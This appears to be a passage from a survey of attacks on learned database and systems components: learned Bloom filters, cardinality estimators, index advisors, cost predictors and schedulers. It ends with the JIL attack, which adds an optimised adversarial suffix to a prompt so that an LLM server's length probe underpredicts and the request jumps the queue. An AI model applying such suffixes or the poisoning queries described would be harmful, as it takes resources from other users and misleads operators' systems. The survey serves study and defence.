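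Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, found a simple attack on a sketch that estimates the size of a set. The attacker takes a pool of items, requests size estimates for many random halves of the pool, and ranks each item by how high the estimates tended to be when it was included. The top-ranked items are mostly the ones with extreme priorities. The sketch overestimates the size of a set built from the top of the ranking by about 40 per cent and underestimates one built from the bottom by about the same percentage. A sketch with 1,024 stored values would normally be off by about 3 per cent.

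In the tests, the attack needed between 256 and 8,192 queries, four times the number of values the sketch stores. None of the queries depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker might be able to work from a log of normal use. Ahmadian and Cohen also prove that a cleverer way of reading the known types of sketch would not prevent such attacks, but would only raise the number of queries needed to roughly the square of the sketch size.

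Hostile queries can make classical Bloom filters fail as well as learned ones, so machine learning does not cause every such failure. A classical filter is accurate only when queries are chosen independently of its hash functions, which a system can keep secret. The accuracy of a learned filter also depends on queries being chosen independently of the pattern in the data, which an attacker may already know.

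### Games that define security

Proving that a filter resists such attacks requires first defining what the attacker can do and what counts as success. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) defines both through a game.

1. The attacker chooses the n members of the set.
2. The system builds the filter, using random choices that the attacker can't see.
3. The attacker sends up to t queries and can use each answer to choose the next query.
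4. The attacker names a new item that is neither a member nor an earlier query, and wins if the filter says "yes" to it.

A filter with error rate ε is secure if no attacker wins with probability above ε, the success rate of a blind guess. An ordinary learned filter falls far short of this standard because the attacker knows the set, can train a similar model on it, and can search for a non-member that the model scores highly.

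Naor and Yogev protect classical filters by passing every item through a pseudorandom permutation, a scrambling function controlled by a secret key, before storing or testing it. The usual choice is AES, the standard encryption cipher. The attacker can still pick any item, but what reaches the filter looks random, so choosing items carefully gives no advantage. The defense adds only the memory for the key, typically 128 bits however large the set is, and one encryption per query, which most modern processors perform in hardware.

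The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers generally believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Naor and Yogev show that the assumption is necessary, because without one-way functions an efficient attacker could defeat any filter that uses less memory than the list itself. They also give a filter that resists attackers with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows with the number of queries it must withstand.

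*Bet-or-Pass* (Naor and Oved, 2022) closed a gap in the game, which can count a filter as secure even when an attacker can tell that it is broken. For example, a filter might have a 0.5 per cent chance of being built broken, so that it answers "yes" to everything, and otherwise have an error rate of 0.5 per cent. An attacker who must always name an item wins about 1 per cent of the time, so the filter counts as secure at ε = 1 per cent. But twenty random queries are enough to reveal whether it is broken. In the paper's stricter game, the attacker may decline to bet. A correct bet earns 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), so blind guessing breaks even on average. An attacker who bets only when all twenty answers are "yes" makes an average profit of about 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the filter is insecure.

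The difference matters to an organisation that runs many filters, because an attacker can test all of them, find the broken ones, and attack those at the same time. Naor and Oved prove that a different keyed design, which stores short fingerprints in a hash table, is secure in the stricter game.

### A backup behind every prediction

Encrypting the input would make a learned filter useless, because the classifier relies on features of the URL that encryption removes. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore apply secret keys after the model, in two backup filters that each have their own key. Members that score above τ go into filter A and the rest go into filter B. The model still scores every query, but the score only determines which filter to check, so a high score alone no longer produces a "yes".

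Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 per cent of ordinary non-members score above τ, that filter A errs on 5 per cent of the non-members it sees, and that filter B errs on 0.5 per cent. The overall false-positive rate on ordinary queries is 0.005 × 0.05 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.5 per cent. An attacker who sends only high-scoring non-members raises it to 5 per cent, whereas the same attack on an ordinary learned filter would raise it to 100 per cent. In general, the attacker cannot raise the rate above that of the weaker backup filter.

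The proof covers an attacker who can run the training and construction procedures at will and so has white-box knowledge of the model. Only the two keys stay hidden. Compared with an ordinary learned filter, the design needs a second backup filter of the same size, plus 256 bits for the keys. A second version uses Naor and Oved's fingerprint tables and is secure in the bet-or-pass game. Both versions rely on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

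A learned filter secured this way can still be less accurate than a classical one. Almashaqbeh and colleagues calculated error rates for filters storing 1.7 million URLs in 2 MB of memory, half of which the learned filter used for its model. The learned filter had a lower error rate than Naor and Yogev's keyed classical filter as long as less than half of the queries were hostile. Above that, the classical filter did better. The model's megabyte doesn't help against hostile queries, because the attacker can always target the weaker backup filter. The calculation assumes that a model errs a quarter as often as a classical filter of the same size, a ratio taken from earlier work.

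They also built the filters and tested them on about 223,000 malicious and 428,000 harmless URLs. The learned versions nearly always had lower error rates for the same amount of memory, though the gap closed as memory grew. The queries were a random sample of harmless URLs, so the test measures normal performance, and the evidence for security comes from the proofs.

### Open problems

The proofs cover only sets that never change, but many systems add items all the time. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) lists as an open problem whether any learned filter can accept insertions and still be provably robust in a meaningful sense.

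The games also don't cover an attacker who finds one false positive and sends it a million times, because they count only new items. Adaptive filters handle repetition but, as Naor and Oved point out, their analysis assumes that the attacker can't use earlier answers to find new false positives. Keyed filters prevent the attacker from doing so. Combining the two looks natural, but Tirmazi also lists as an open question whether one filter can be secure in the bet-or-pass game with repetition allowed.

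The paper makes progress on three of the ten problems. It proves that security in a rival framework, where the attacker can insert items and inspect the filter's memory, implies security in Naor and Yogev's original game. It also shows that a standard Bloom filter with secret hash functions can fail the bet-or-pass game, but the proof only works if there is a real chance that every bit in the array is 1. In a filter of normal size, about half the bits are 1, so the practical case remains open.

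The third contribution protects the members' privacy by adding random decoys to the set before the system builds the filter or trains the model. This would be hard to use for URLs because each possible non-member becomes a decoy with a fixed probability. There are so many possible URLs that even a tiny probability would add far more decoys than there are real members.

### Blocklists and key-value stores

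On a URL blocklist, a false positive makes the browser warn a user about a harmless page. The filter has no false negatives, so an attacker can't use its errors to hide a listed malicious page. An attacker could more plausibly harm a legitimate site by circulating links to it that trigger warnings. The classifiers in Almashaqbeh and colleagues' test use features such as the URL's length and number of digits, and anyone who shares a link can often add characters to the end without breaking it. The harm is more direct with a list of approved email senders, where every false positive lets a spammer through.

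Keyed designs help only if the key stays secret. A key can realistically stay secret on a mail server, but a browser that includes the whole filter also includes the key, so an attacker can get the key by installing the browser.

In a key-value store, false positives slow lookups but don't make the answers wrong. LevelDB and RocksDB keep their data in sorted files called runs, with one Bloom filter in memory for each. If there are ten runs and each filter errs on 1 per cent of missing keys, looking up a missing key takes 0.1 unnecessary disk reads on average. An attacker who knows keys that all ten filters accept can force ten unnecessary reads per lookup. If the hash functions are public, an attacker can search for such keys or fill the filters by inserting keys. If the filters were learned, a user who can only read might find such keys by imitating real ones, particularly if the ten models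 had learned similar patterns. Tirmazi's keyed versions of the two stores limit the damage without noticeably slowing them, but for the reason given above, keying would not protect a classifier placed in front of the filters.

The restriction to fixed sets matters less here, because the store writes each run once and builds its filter then. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Sabale and colleagues found that learned filters took at least 100 times as long to build as the alternatives and up to 10,000 times as long to query. Part of that gap comes from comparing Python code with C and C++, but running the model took most of the query time, and a slow enough model would cancel the time the filter is supposed to save.

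## Query optimisers and cost predictors in databases

Indexes and Bloom filters help a database find individual records, while the query optimiser decides how to carry out a whole query. The Db2 example showed how much a query's running time can depend on the optimiser's estimates. Some learned components make those estimates, and others predict how long a finished plan will take to run. An attacker who misleads either kind can make a query slow, but anyone can do that by asking for enough data, so it isn't obvious that the attacker gains anything by misleading the model.

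### From row counts to a plan

An optimiser compares plans by giving each one a cost, which it calculates from estimated row counts, also called cardinalities. Negi, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-Loss*, give a small example with three tables, A, B and C, which hold 4, 2 and 2 rows. Plan 1 joins A with B and then adds C. Plan 2 joins A with C and then adds B. If the cost of a join is the number of rows that go into it, then

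cost of plan 1 = (|A| + |B|) + (|A ⋈ B| + |C|)

cost of plan 2 = (|A| + |C|) + (|A ⋈ C| + |B|)

where |A ⋈ B| is the number of rows that result from joining A and B. The true sizes of the two intermediate results are 5 for A ⋈ B and 8 for A ⋈ C, so plan 1 costs 13 and plan 2 costs 16. An estimator that doubles both sizes, to 10 and 16, puts the costs at 18 and 24, and the optimiser still chooses plan 1. Another estimator doubles only the size of A ⋈ B and gets A ⋈ C exactly right. It is more accurate, but the costs are now 18 and 16, and the optimiser chooses the worse plan. An attacker therefore has to distort one estimate relative to another. Inflating all of them equally may change nothing.

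The wrong plan in this example requires only 23 per cent more work, but choosing the wrong join method can add far more. A hash join reads each table once, so joining M rows with N rows takes work proportional to M + N. A nested loop join compares every row of one table with every row of the other, making M × N comparisons. If one side has a single row and the other has a million, the nested loop makes one pass over the larger table and builds no hash table, so it is a sensible choice when the optimiser estimates one row. If that side actually has 100,000 rows, the nested loop makes 100 billion comparisons, whereas a hash join would read 1.1 million rows. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark query on which switching from a hash join to a nested loop added about 92,000 seconds, or more than a day.

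Conventional estimators also tend to make large errors on queries with many joins and conditions, according to *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2024). The paper surveys an alternative that gives the optimiser an upper bound on the number of rows, which holds for every database that fits the stored statistics.

### Learned estimators and Bao

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, sort learned estimators into two groups. Regression methods learn from example queries whose row counts are known. Db2's network works this way, although its example queries are artificial. Joint distribution methods learn from the rows themselves and estimate how often combinations of values occur. Some of them split the probability of a combination into a chain:

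P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of ten million registered cars are Ferraris, that 10 per cent of all cars are red, and that half the Ferraris are red. An estimator that treats make and colour as independent multiplies 0.001 by 0.1 and predicts 1,000 red Ferraris. An estimator that uses the chain rule instead multiplies 0.001 by 0.5, the probability that a Ferrari is red, and gets the correct figure of 5,000.

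The usual measure of accuracy is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low. Estimating 100 rows when there are 10 gives a q-error of 10, and so does estimating 10 when there are 100. Wang and colleagues compared five learned estimators with nine conventional ones on data that did not change. The learned ones were more accurate, but most took 10 to 1,000 times as long to train and run as the estimators in existing databases.

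Bao, a learned component from 2021, chooses among plans produced by the conventional optimiser, which still estimates the row counts. The optimiser plans each query several times under different settings, such as one that forbids nested loop joins. A neural network then predicts the running time of each plan from its structure and its estimated row counts and costs. Bao usually runs the plan with the lowest predicted time, but sometimes runs another to learn more about it. It adds the measured time to its training data and retrains the network periodically. An attacker who wants to mislead Bao with a crafted query has to do so through the optimiser's plans, because the network does not receive the query itself.

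### Why misleading the optimiser may add little

In their survey of learned systems, Schuster and colleagues do not count adversarial inputs as an added risk for query optimisers, because anyone who can submit crafted queries can already submit resource-intensive ones. For example, joining two tables of a million rows each with no condition to link them produces a trillion rows under any plan, so an attacker can use that query to overload the server without targeting the model. Schuster and colleagues exclude job schedulers for the same reason, since a user who can submit jobs can submit resource-intensive ones.

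This argument works well for users who write their own queries, but less well for people who reach the database through an application. A visitor to a shopping site, for example, fills in a price range and a category, and the site puts those values into a query that its programmers wrote. The visitor can't remove a join condition, so the only way to make the query slow might be to find values that the learned estimator gets badly wrong. Even then, conventional statistics might be just as inaccurate for some values.

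The argument also depends on the database running a resource-intensive query when it receives one. Many systems try to identify such queries in advance and delay them, charge for them or refuse them. If a model identifies them, an attacker who can already write a resource-intensive query still needs the model to underestimate the resources it will use. Schuster and colleagues therefore count performance predictors, the models that forecast a query's time or resource use, as exposed to adversarial inputs.

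### Where the predicted cost decides what runs

Amazon Redshift, a cloud data warehouse, predicts how long each query will take before running it. Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Stage*, explain that the prediction determines whether a query waits, joins a special queue for short queries, runs on the customer's main cluster or goes to an extra one. It also sets the query's priority and the size of any new cluster. When the predictor mistakes a long query for a short one, that query can hold up the short queries behind it. A short query that looks long may wait for minutes. In such a system the error does gain the attacker something, because an honest prediction would have sent the heavy query to the slow queue, away from the resources reserved for short ones. (The next section deals with priority gained this way.)

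The predictor that Wu and colleagues propose has three stages. A cache stores the running times of recent queries, which covers many cases because more than 60 per cent of Redshift queries repeat one from the previous 24 hours. If the cache has no match, a small model trained on the customer's own cluster predicts the running time and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A larger model, trained across many customers, is used only if the small model's prediction is uncertain and longer than a couple of seconds. In a simulation on 300 heavily used clusters, the three-stage predictor cut average query latency by 20 per cent compared with the older predictor.

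Wu and colleagues' design suggests two possible attacks, although they did not study any. If the small model predicts that a slow query will be short, the query never reaches the larger model, whose prediction would be most useful in that case. The cache matches queries by features derived from their plans, so a slow query with the same features as a fast one would receive the fast one's prediction. Either attack would have to come from inside the customer's organisation or through one of its applications, because each customer has separate clusters.

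Redshift limits the damage by checking each query's actual running time, so a misprediction cannot defeat the check. According to AWS's manual page *Short query acceleration*, a query that runs past the limit for short queries moves back to an ordinary queue. Administrators can set the limit between 1 and 20 seconds or let Redshift choose it. An attacker could still send many long queries and occupy the queue for short queries for a few seconds with each.

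Overestimates can cost money. According to *Auto-WLM*, Amazon Redshift's production workload manager uses models to predict how long queries will take and how much memory they will need, and it adds clusters when demand rises. *Intelligent Scaling in Amazon Redshift* describes a later system that also provisions computing power for heavy queries. If such a system relied on a prediction that an attacker could inflate, the customer would pay for unneeded capacity.

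A mild prediction error may have no effect. *Tailwind* (2026) describes a system that sends queries to specialised accelerators when it expects them to finish sooner there. When the researchers distorted the predicted running times, the system kept most of its speed advantage up to a q-error of 3, although on one benchmark the limit was 1.6. Beyond that, overestimated running times for the ordinary database made slow accelerators look worthwhile. The researchers tested overestimates up to 13-fold but underestimates only up to about twofold, and an attacker needs an underestimate to make a heavy query look light.

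*Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses* (2026) proposes but does not deploy a predictor that would warn users about expensive queries and could hold automated ones for review if their predicted cost passed a threshold. Because the model does badly on the rare, very expensive queries, the paper advises against making irreversible scheduling decisions based on high predictions alone. This protects honest users when the model overestimates the cost of their queries, but it does not stop an expensive query that the model predicts to be cheap, since that query never reaches the threshold.

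The clearest case for an added risk is GraphQL, a language that lets web applications request nested data from a service. A request might ask for 100 followers of an account, 100 followers of each of those, and 100 followers of each of those in turn, so the last level alone can contain a million entries (100 × 100 × 100). *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (2020) reports that a majority of GraphQL schemas, the definitions of what clients can request, leave services open to high-cost queries. It also reports that GitHub's service accepted a request for an exponentially large result, a problem GitHub has since fixed. The paper proposes a static analysis, proven correct, that calculates an upper bound on a request's cost from its text.

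Mavroudeas and colleagues (2021), in *Learning GraphQL Query Costs*, argue that worst-case analysis tends to grossly overestimate costs. If most accounts have only a dozen followers, the request above returns about 1,700 entries at the last level, and a service that assumes a million will turn away harmless users. Their model learns from past requests and responses and predicts costs much more accurately, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee. Because it has learned from typical accounts, it may predict a low cost for a request that starts from an account whose followers all have thousands of followers. The non-learned baseline would have refused that request, so the model adds a risk even though the attacker could always write the request.

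### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Whether an attacker can find such inputs depends on how the models behave away from typical queries. In an early test, Wang and colleagues checked learned estimators against simple logical rules, such as that a stricter condition should never raise the estimate and that an impossible condition should match no rows. Most of the estimators broke at least one rule. These violations matter because an attacker who can see the estimates can find them easily, by narrowing a condition and checking whether the estimate rises, without knowing any true row count.

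Negi and colleagues found that models trained to minimise q-error were also sensitive to small changes in the queries. On queries somewhat different from those in training, the resulting plans ran up to 1.5 times slower on average than plans based on PostgreSQL's default estimates, even though the models were more accurate overall. Training the models to minimise the cost of the resulting plan mostly avoided this.

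These errors are accidental, and a system that tolerates them can still be vulnerable to errors chosen by an attacker. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which outdated estimators still performed well after more than 30 per cent of the data had changed. They then chose which rows differed between the training data and the current data, and a difference of only 0.8 per cent raised the 90th-percentile q-error a thousandfold and the total running time by up to 20 times on two benchmarks.

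Li and colleagues' method works without access to the model. A good estimator closely matches the true row counts of the data it trained on, whatever its internal design, so they use the true counts as a substitute for it. They then look for the rows that contribute most to the results of the target queries. In the simplest case, no row had a certain value when the model was trained, so the model predicts zero matches for it. A single new row with that value can join with many rows in other tables, but the optimiser picks a nested loop because the predicted count is zero. Finding the best set of rows is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, but they give an efficient approximation with a proved limit on how far it falls short of the best set.

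This is more a worst case than a practical attack. The attacker needs permission to change rows and detailed knowledge of the data, and the damage lasts only until the database retrains the model. Some of the same changes would probably also mislead conventional statistics, which go out of date too. Li and colleagues call the attack poisoning, but the harm occurs because the trained model's parameters stay fixed while the data changes.

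Ordinary poisoning is easier when an estimator learns from its users' queries. In *PACE* (2024), an attacker with no permission to change the data runs a small set of crafted queries. The database updates its estimator with them, and later estimates for other queries get worse. The attack reduced accuracy by a factor of 178 and database performance by a factor of 10. Li and colleagues point out that it has little effect on estimators that learn only from the rows. Db2's estimator learns only from the rows, so it is safe from this attack.

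More recent work on changing conditions concerns accidental shift. *SWatcher+* (Liu, Capol and colleagues, 2026) monitors a running database to decide when to retrain an estimator and when to correct its estimates. The first version tracked the true row counts of a sample of past query conditions, which added 116 seconds of work to save 66 seconds of query time. The final version watches only the estimates whose errors lead to worse plans. With one common estimator, it beat periodic retraining on 14 of 16 query templates.

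Monitoring of this kind would give partial protection against an attacker. After a query runs slowly once, the system can use its measured row counts to correct the next estimate, so the attacker would need to keep finding new queries, though each would still succeed the first time. The simpler version retrains the model when the 90th-percentile error gets too high. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because a handful of extreme errors hardly affects it, and such errors are common in learned estimators and usually don't mean that the whole model needs replacing. But a careful attacker would also produce only a few extreme errors, which would hardly affect the measure either.

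### Index advisors

An index advisor recommends which indexes a database should build to speed up a set of queries, called a workload. Conventional advisors add or remove candidate indexes by fixed rules. Learned ones usually train by reinforcement learning, trying out choices and receiving a reward when these reduce the workload's cost. In *TRAP* (2024), Zhou, Lin and colleagues tested six conventional and four learned advisors by making small changes to the queries in a workload.

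The attack changes at most five tokens per query, under one of three sets of rules. The strictest allows only values to change, such as a film category. The second also allows columns to be replaced with others already in the query, and the loosest allows new columns and conditions from the same tables. A neural network rewrites each query token by token. It first learns SQL from 20,000 randomly altered workloads, then learns through reinforcement learning which changes make an advisor choose badly. The attack is black-box, but training the network requires the advisor's recommendations, which an ordinary database user might not be able to see.

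The advisor's utility is the share of the running cost that its indexes save compared with a baseline:

utility = 1 − (cost with the advisor's indexes) / (cost with the baseline's indexes)

On average, the altered queries removed 49 per cent of the utility on TPC-H, a standard benchmark, 39 per cent on the larger TPC-DS, and 52 per cent on a set of real banking transactions. Attacks that could change columns did almost 90 per cent more damage than those restricted to values. For many of the advisors on TPC-DS, random changes caused losses below 0.5 per cent, even though the random method could produce five times as many altered queries. Testing with random variations would therefore have made these advisors appear robust.

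The averages don't show that learning makes index advisors more vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues found that both learned and conventional advisors fail, but they measured conventional advisors against having no indexes and learned advisors against a conventional advisor's indexes. Suppose that a workload costs 100 without indexes and 40 with a conventional advisor's indexes, which gives that advisor a utility of 0.6. An attack that raises the cost from 40 to 70 halves the utility. If a learned advisor reduces the cost to 34, its utility is 0.15, because its baseline is 40. An attack that raises the cost from 34 to 37 also halves the utility, although the cost rises by only 3 instead of 30.

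The harm is also to the altered queries themselves, because the experiment measures how well the new indexes serve the new workload. An attacker who used the method on a shared database would mainly slow down their own queries. To harm other users, the indexes chosen for the altered queries would have to use so much of a limited storage budget that they displaced indexes those users needed. The experiment did not test this.

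Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* that a small number of injected queries could make index advisors that retrain on recent workloads perform badly. This attack better suits a shared database, since the attacker only has to add queries and doesn't need to change those of other users.

### Timing Bao to discover past queries

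Bao also learns from its users' queries, and Schuster and colleagues used this to find out which queries other people had run. Suppose a hospital's staff share a database, and an attacker among them wants to know whether a colleague has searched for a particular diagnosis. If the colleague has run that query, Bao has trained on its plan and running time, and may now choose a different plan for it, often a faster one. The attacker sends the same query and times it. The attacker can repeat this several times before Bao next retrains, which helps to average out noise, but needs some idea of how long the query takes under each plan.

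The experiment used 100 training queries and 167 target queries. Schuster and colleagues scored the attack separately for different groups of targets by precision, the share of the attacker's positive guesses that were right, and recall, the share of past queries the attacker found. Separating the groups makes sense because queries differ in how much they can reveal. If Bao would choose the same plan with or without the earlier query, or if the alternative plans take about equally long, the timing contains no useful signal, however often the attacker repeats the measurement.

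The colleague's query enters Bao's training data, which affects the plan Bao chooses and therefore how long the attacker waits. This attack can work even when Bao's predictions are correct. A more accurate model could even leak more, because the timing difference comes from learning from a single past query. Refusing resource-intensive queries wouldn't help, since the attacker's query may use few resources.

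A conventional optimiser that works from table statistics doesn't change its plan because a colleague ran a query, so Bao, a learned optimiser, adds a new way for information about that query to leak. Databases with conventional optimisers have a related leak, because a table the colleague recently used may still be in memory and so load faster. That trace disappears when other data replace the table in memory, whereas Bao's lasts as long as the colleague's query influences the trained model.

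## Schedulers that rank jobs by predicted length

A scheduler, the part of a system that decides which waiting job runs next, often favours jobs it expects to be short, as Amazon Redshift does with its queue for short queries. If a trained model predicts the length, a user who makes a long job look short can get ahead of other users. Heavy use of the system doesn't provide this priority, so the argument that an attacker could overload the system anyway is not enough to dismiss the attack.

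### Why short jobs go first

The simplest scheduling rule is first come, first served, but it lets one long job delay many short ones. Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *Scheduling* gives the example of one 100-second job and two 10-second jobs that arrive almost together. If the long job runs first, the jobs finish after 100, 110 and 120 seconds, an average of 110. If it runs last, they finish after 10, 20 and 120 seconds, an average of 50.

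When all jobs arrive together, the shortest-job-first rule minimizes their average completion time. If a job of length *a* is immediately followed by a shorter job of length *b*, swapping them makes the shorter job finish earlier by *a* and the longer job finish later by *b*, without affecting any other job. Because *a* is greater than *b*, the total completion time falls. Repeating such swaps until none is left sorts the jobs from shortest to longest. If jobs arrive at different times, the scheduler can interrupt a running job whenever a new one has less work left.

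The rule requires knowing each job's length in advance, which a scheduler rarely does. Operating systems often observe jobs as they run instead. In a multi-level feedback queue, every job starts with high priority and drops to a lower level once it has used its allotment of processor time, so that long jobs end up with low priority. The textbook's chapter on these queues explains how a user could cheat a simple version. A job that paused just before its allotment ran out, for instance to read a file, kept its priority and received a new allotment. By doing this repeatedly, it could nearly monopolise the processor. The scheduler can prevent this by counting all the time a job has used at a level, however often it pauses.

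### Why language-model servers predict length

A language model generates its answer one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. The server can measure the prompt's length when a request arrives, but not the answer's length until the model finishes. It processes many requests together in a batch, and after each token it can remove finished requests and admit waiting ones.

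Observing jobs and demoting the long ones is less attractive here because interruptions take a lot of memory or time. For each running request, the server keeps intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) puts the cache for a single 512-token request at 2.3 GB or more for GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. If the server interrupts a request, it has to keep this cache in scarce memory, move it elsewhere, or discard it and redo the work later. Predicting the length before starting avoids many of these interruptions.

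### What one false prediction does

Suppose a server runs one job at a time, and three benign jobs are waiting that take 100, 200 and 300 units of time. An attacker submits a job that takes 400. If the scheduler predicts the lengths correctly, it runs the jobs shortest first, and they finish at times 100, 300, 600 and 1,000.

Suppose the attacker gets the scheduler to predict 66 units for the attacker's 400-unit job. That job then runs first and finishes at 400 instead of 1,000. The benign jobs finish at 500, 700 and 1,000, each 400 units later than before, and the average over all four jobs rises from 500 to 650.

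The attacker saves 600 units, the combined length of the overtaken jobs, while the other users lose 1,200 in total. Their total loss can never be smaller than the attacker's gain, because each overtaken job has to wait for the attacker's entire job, which is longer. The shortest job has the largest proportional delay, taking five times as long to finish as it would without the attack.

As with query plans, a prediction error has no effect unless it changes the order. Any prediction below 100 would have had the same effect as 66. With a prediction of 250, the attacker's job would have overtaken only the longest benign job and finished at 700.

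### Misreported jobs on a cluster

The first evidence that users can exploit a learned scheduler comes from Decima, which *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) introduced. Decima assigns work on a cluster, a group of machines that share large data-processing jobs. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which need the results of others, and each stage consists of tasks that can run in parallel. A graph neural network receives features such as the number of remaining tasks and their average duration, passes information along the graph, and scores every stage that is ready to run. The highest-scoring stage runs next.

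Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't benefit by misrepresenting their jobs. They started from a cluster state in which Decima would pick another user's job. A cheating user could then overstate the total duration and number of tasks of any stage that was ready to run, by up to 20 times, as long as the average task didn't get shorter. Decima passed if no such report got the cheating user's job picked next.

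The user in this test overstates the job's work, whereas the attacker in the example above understates it. A scheduler that strictly ran the shortest job first would pass the test, because overstating a job's length could only move it back in the queue. Decima learned its policy by trial and error, so a larger job can sometimes get a higher score. First come, first served is strategy-proof against both overstatement and understatement because it ignores length.

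Testing a sample of false reports could miss one that works, so Wu and colleagues built a verifier that covers the whole permitted range. It first calculates limits on each neuron's value across all permitted reports. The unrolled network is 140 layers deep, and the limits become looser with every layer. The verifier then assumes the cheating succeeded and works backwards to find the values the neurons would have needed. If any of these values is outside its neuron's limits, cheating is impossible in that state. If the limits don't settle the question, an exact solver searches for a false report that works. In a separate test with overstatements of up to eight times, the forward calculation alone settled none of the 298 cases, while alternating between forward and backward calculations settled 119.

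When users could overstate by up to 20 times and the solver was available, the verifier proved the property in 257 of 298 cases and found a successful false report in 20. Wu and colleagues also tested whether a false report could get a user's job started within five scheduling steps when an honest report would not. This was possible in 8 of 30 cases and impossible in the other 22.

These figures don't show how often cheating would work in practice. Wu and colleagues chose states in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, and each proof covers only one starting state. They also didn't measure how much time a cheating user would save. The result does show that the weakness exists, and each counterexample is a specific report that anyone can check.

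### TRAIL and its length probe

Users of a language model supply only text, not numbers about their jobs as Decima's users do. TRAIL, a scheduler from Shahout and colleagues, estimates the answer's length from the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. A probe, a small network trained to read one property from hidden states, takes the output of layer 11 and predicts how many tokens remain. The probe has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model they tested, so its predictions add little computation.

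TRAIL updates the prediction after every token and runs the requests with the least predicted work left. To limit the memory that interrupted requests occupy, it can interrupt a request only during its first 0.8 × r tokens, where r is the first predicted length. On Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, TRAIL's average latency was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than that of vLLM, a widely used open-source server that takes requests in order of arrival.

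The limit on interruptions also helps anyone who can lower a request's first prediction. The scheduler can interrupt a request predicted at 400 tokens during its first 320 tokens, but it can interrupt one predicted at 66 only during its first 52. A falsely low prediction therefore moves a request forward in the queue and makes it safe from interruption sooner.

### JIL: a suffix that makes a request look short

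Dai, Shahout and Sharif attacked this design in *Jumping the Line* (October 2026). Shahout had also led the work on TRAIL. The original TRAIL uses a separate small model to make the first prediction from the prompt. In the version they attacked, the probe makes that prediction too, from the layer-11 hidden states averaged over all the tokens of the request.

The probe sorts answers into ten length ranges, or bins, and gives each bin a probability. If pₖ is the probability of bin k and cₖ is a typical length for that bin, the predicted length of request x is

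n̂(x) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₁₀c₁₀

If a predictor has only three bins, with typical lengths of 50, 200 and 450 tokens, and assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it predicts 5 + 60 + 270 = 335 tokens. An attacker who shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 lowers the prediction to 70 tokens.

Their attack, JIL, adds an adversarial suffix δ of 20 tokens to the request and chooses it to

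minimise n̂(x + δ)

where x + δ is the request followed by the suffix. The search is greedy coordinate gradient, described in the opening section, with 30 rounds of up to 64 candidates each. It needs gradients through the probe and the first layers of the language model, so the attacker must have white-box access to both. It also has to start afresh for every request. Nothing in the objective concerns the answer, which the attacker hopes will stay long and useful.

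Dai and colleagues tested four models on 200 Alpaca instructions and 200 opening messages from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The table shows the average reduction in predicted length for both datasets, and the average answer length and win rate for Alpaca only. The win rate is the share of cases in which a language model acting as judge preferred the tested model's answer to the one supplied with Alpaca.

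| Model | Cut in prediction, Alpaca | Cut in prediction, UltraChat | Answer length in tokens, Alpaca | Win rate, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83.4% | 25.3% | 455 → 448 | 84% → 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 32.7% | 410 → 362 | 80.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.6% | 25.4% | 396 → 368 | 89% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 6.9% | 408 → 271 | 93.5% → 63% |

The suffixes lowered the predicted lengths much more than they shortened the answers, so they did mislead the probe. The effect may be smaller on UltraChat because every probe was trained on Alpaca answers.

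The probe was a poor predictor to begin with. It was trained on the dataset's answers, which are much shorter than the ones these models write. On the Alpaca requests, it predicted about 105 tokens for Llama-3-8B, whose answers averaged 455. Its ranking of the requests was also close to random, with a rank correlation of 0.15 between predicted and actual length (1 is a perfect ordering).

Dai and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the lengths of Llama-3-8B's own answers. Its rank correlation on held-out requests was 0.91, but new suffixes cut its average prediction from 416 tokens to 48, so it is clearly not robust. The team reports no scheduling runs with this probe.

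Other recent work on length prediction deals with a different kind of error. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to answers of different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) therefore schedules requests using a distribution of possible lengths instead of a single number. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) also predicts a distribution, from the last-layer hidden states of the model that serves the request. Both take account of chance, but as Dai and colleagues point out, research on robust scheduling has assumed ordinary errors and not users who change their input on purpose. (The theory of algorithms with untrusted predictions, covered under defences, makes no such assumption.)

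### Transfer between models

Suffixes optimised on Llama-3-8B cut Mistral-7B's length predictions by 58.8 per cent on average, compared with 74.8 per cent for suffixes optimised on Mistral-7B itself. Suffixes optimised on Mistral-7B cut Llama-3-8B's length predictions by only 25.2 per cent.

This makes white-box access less necessary, but the test favoured the attacker because the two probes had the same design and training data, which an outsider would have to guess. Dai and colleagues also measured only the predictions and the answers in this test, so they did not establish whether a transferred suffix gets a request served sooner.

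### How much of the speedup comes from the scheduler

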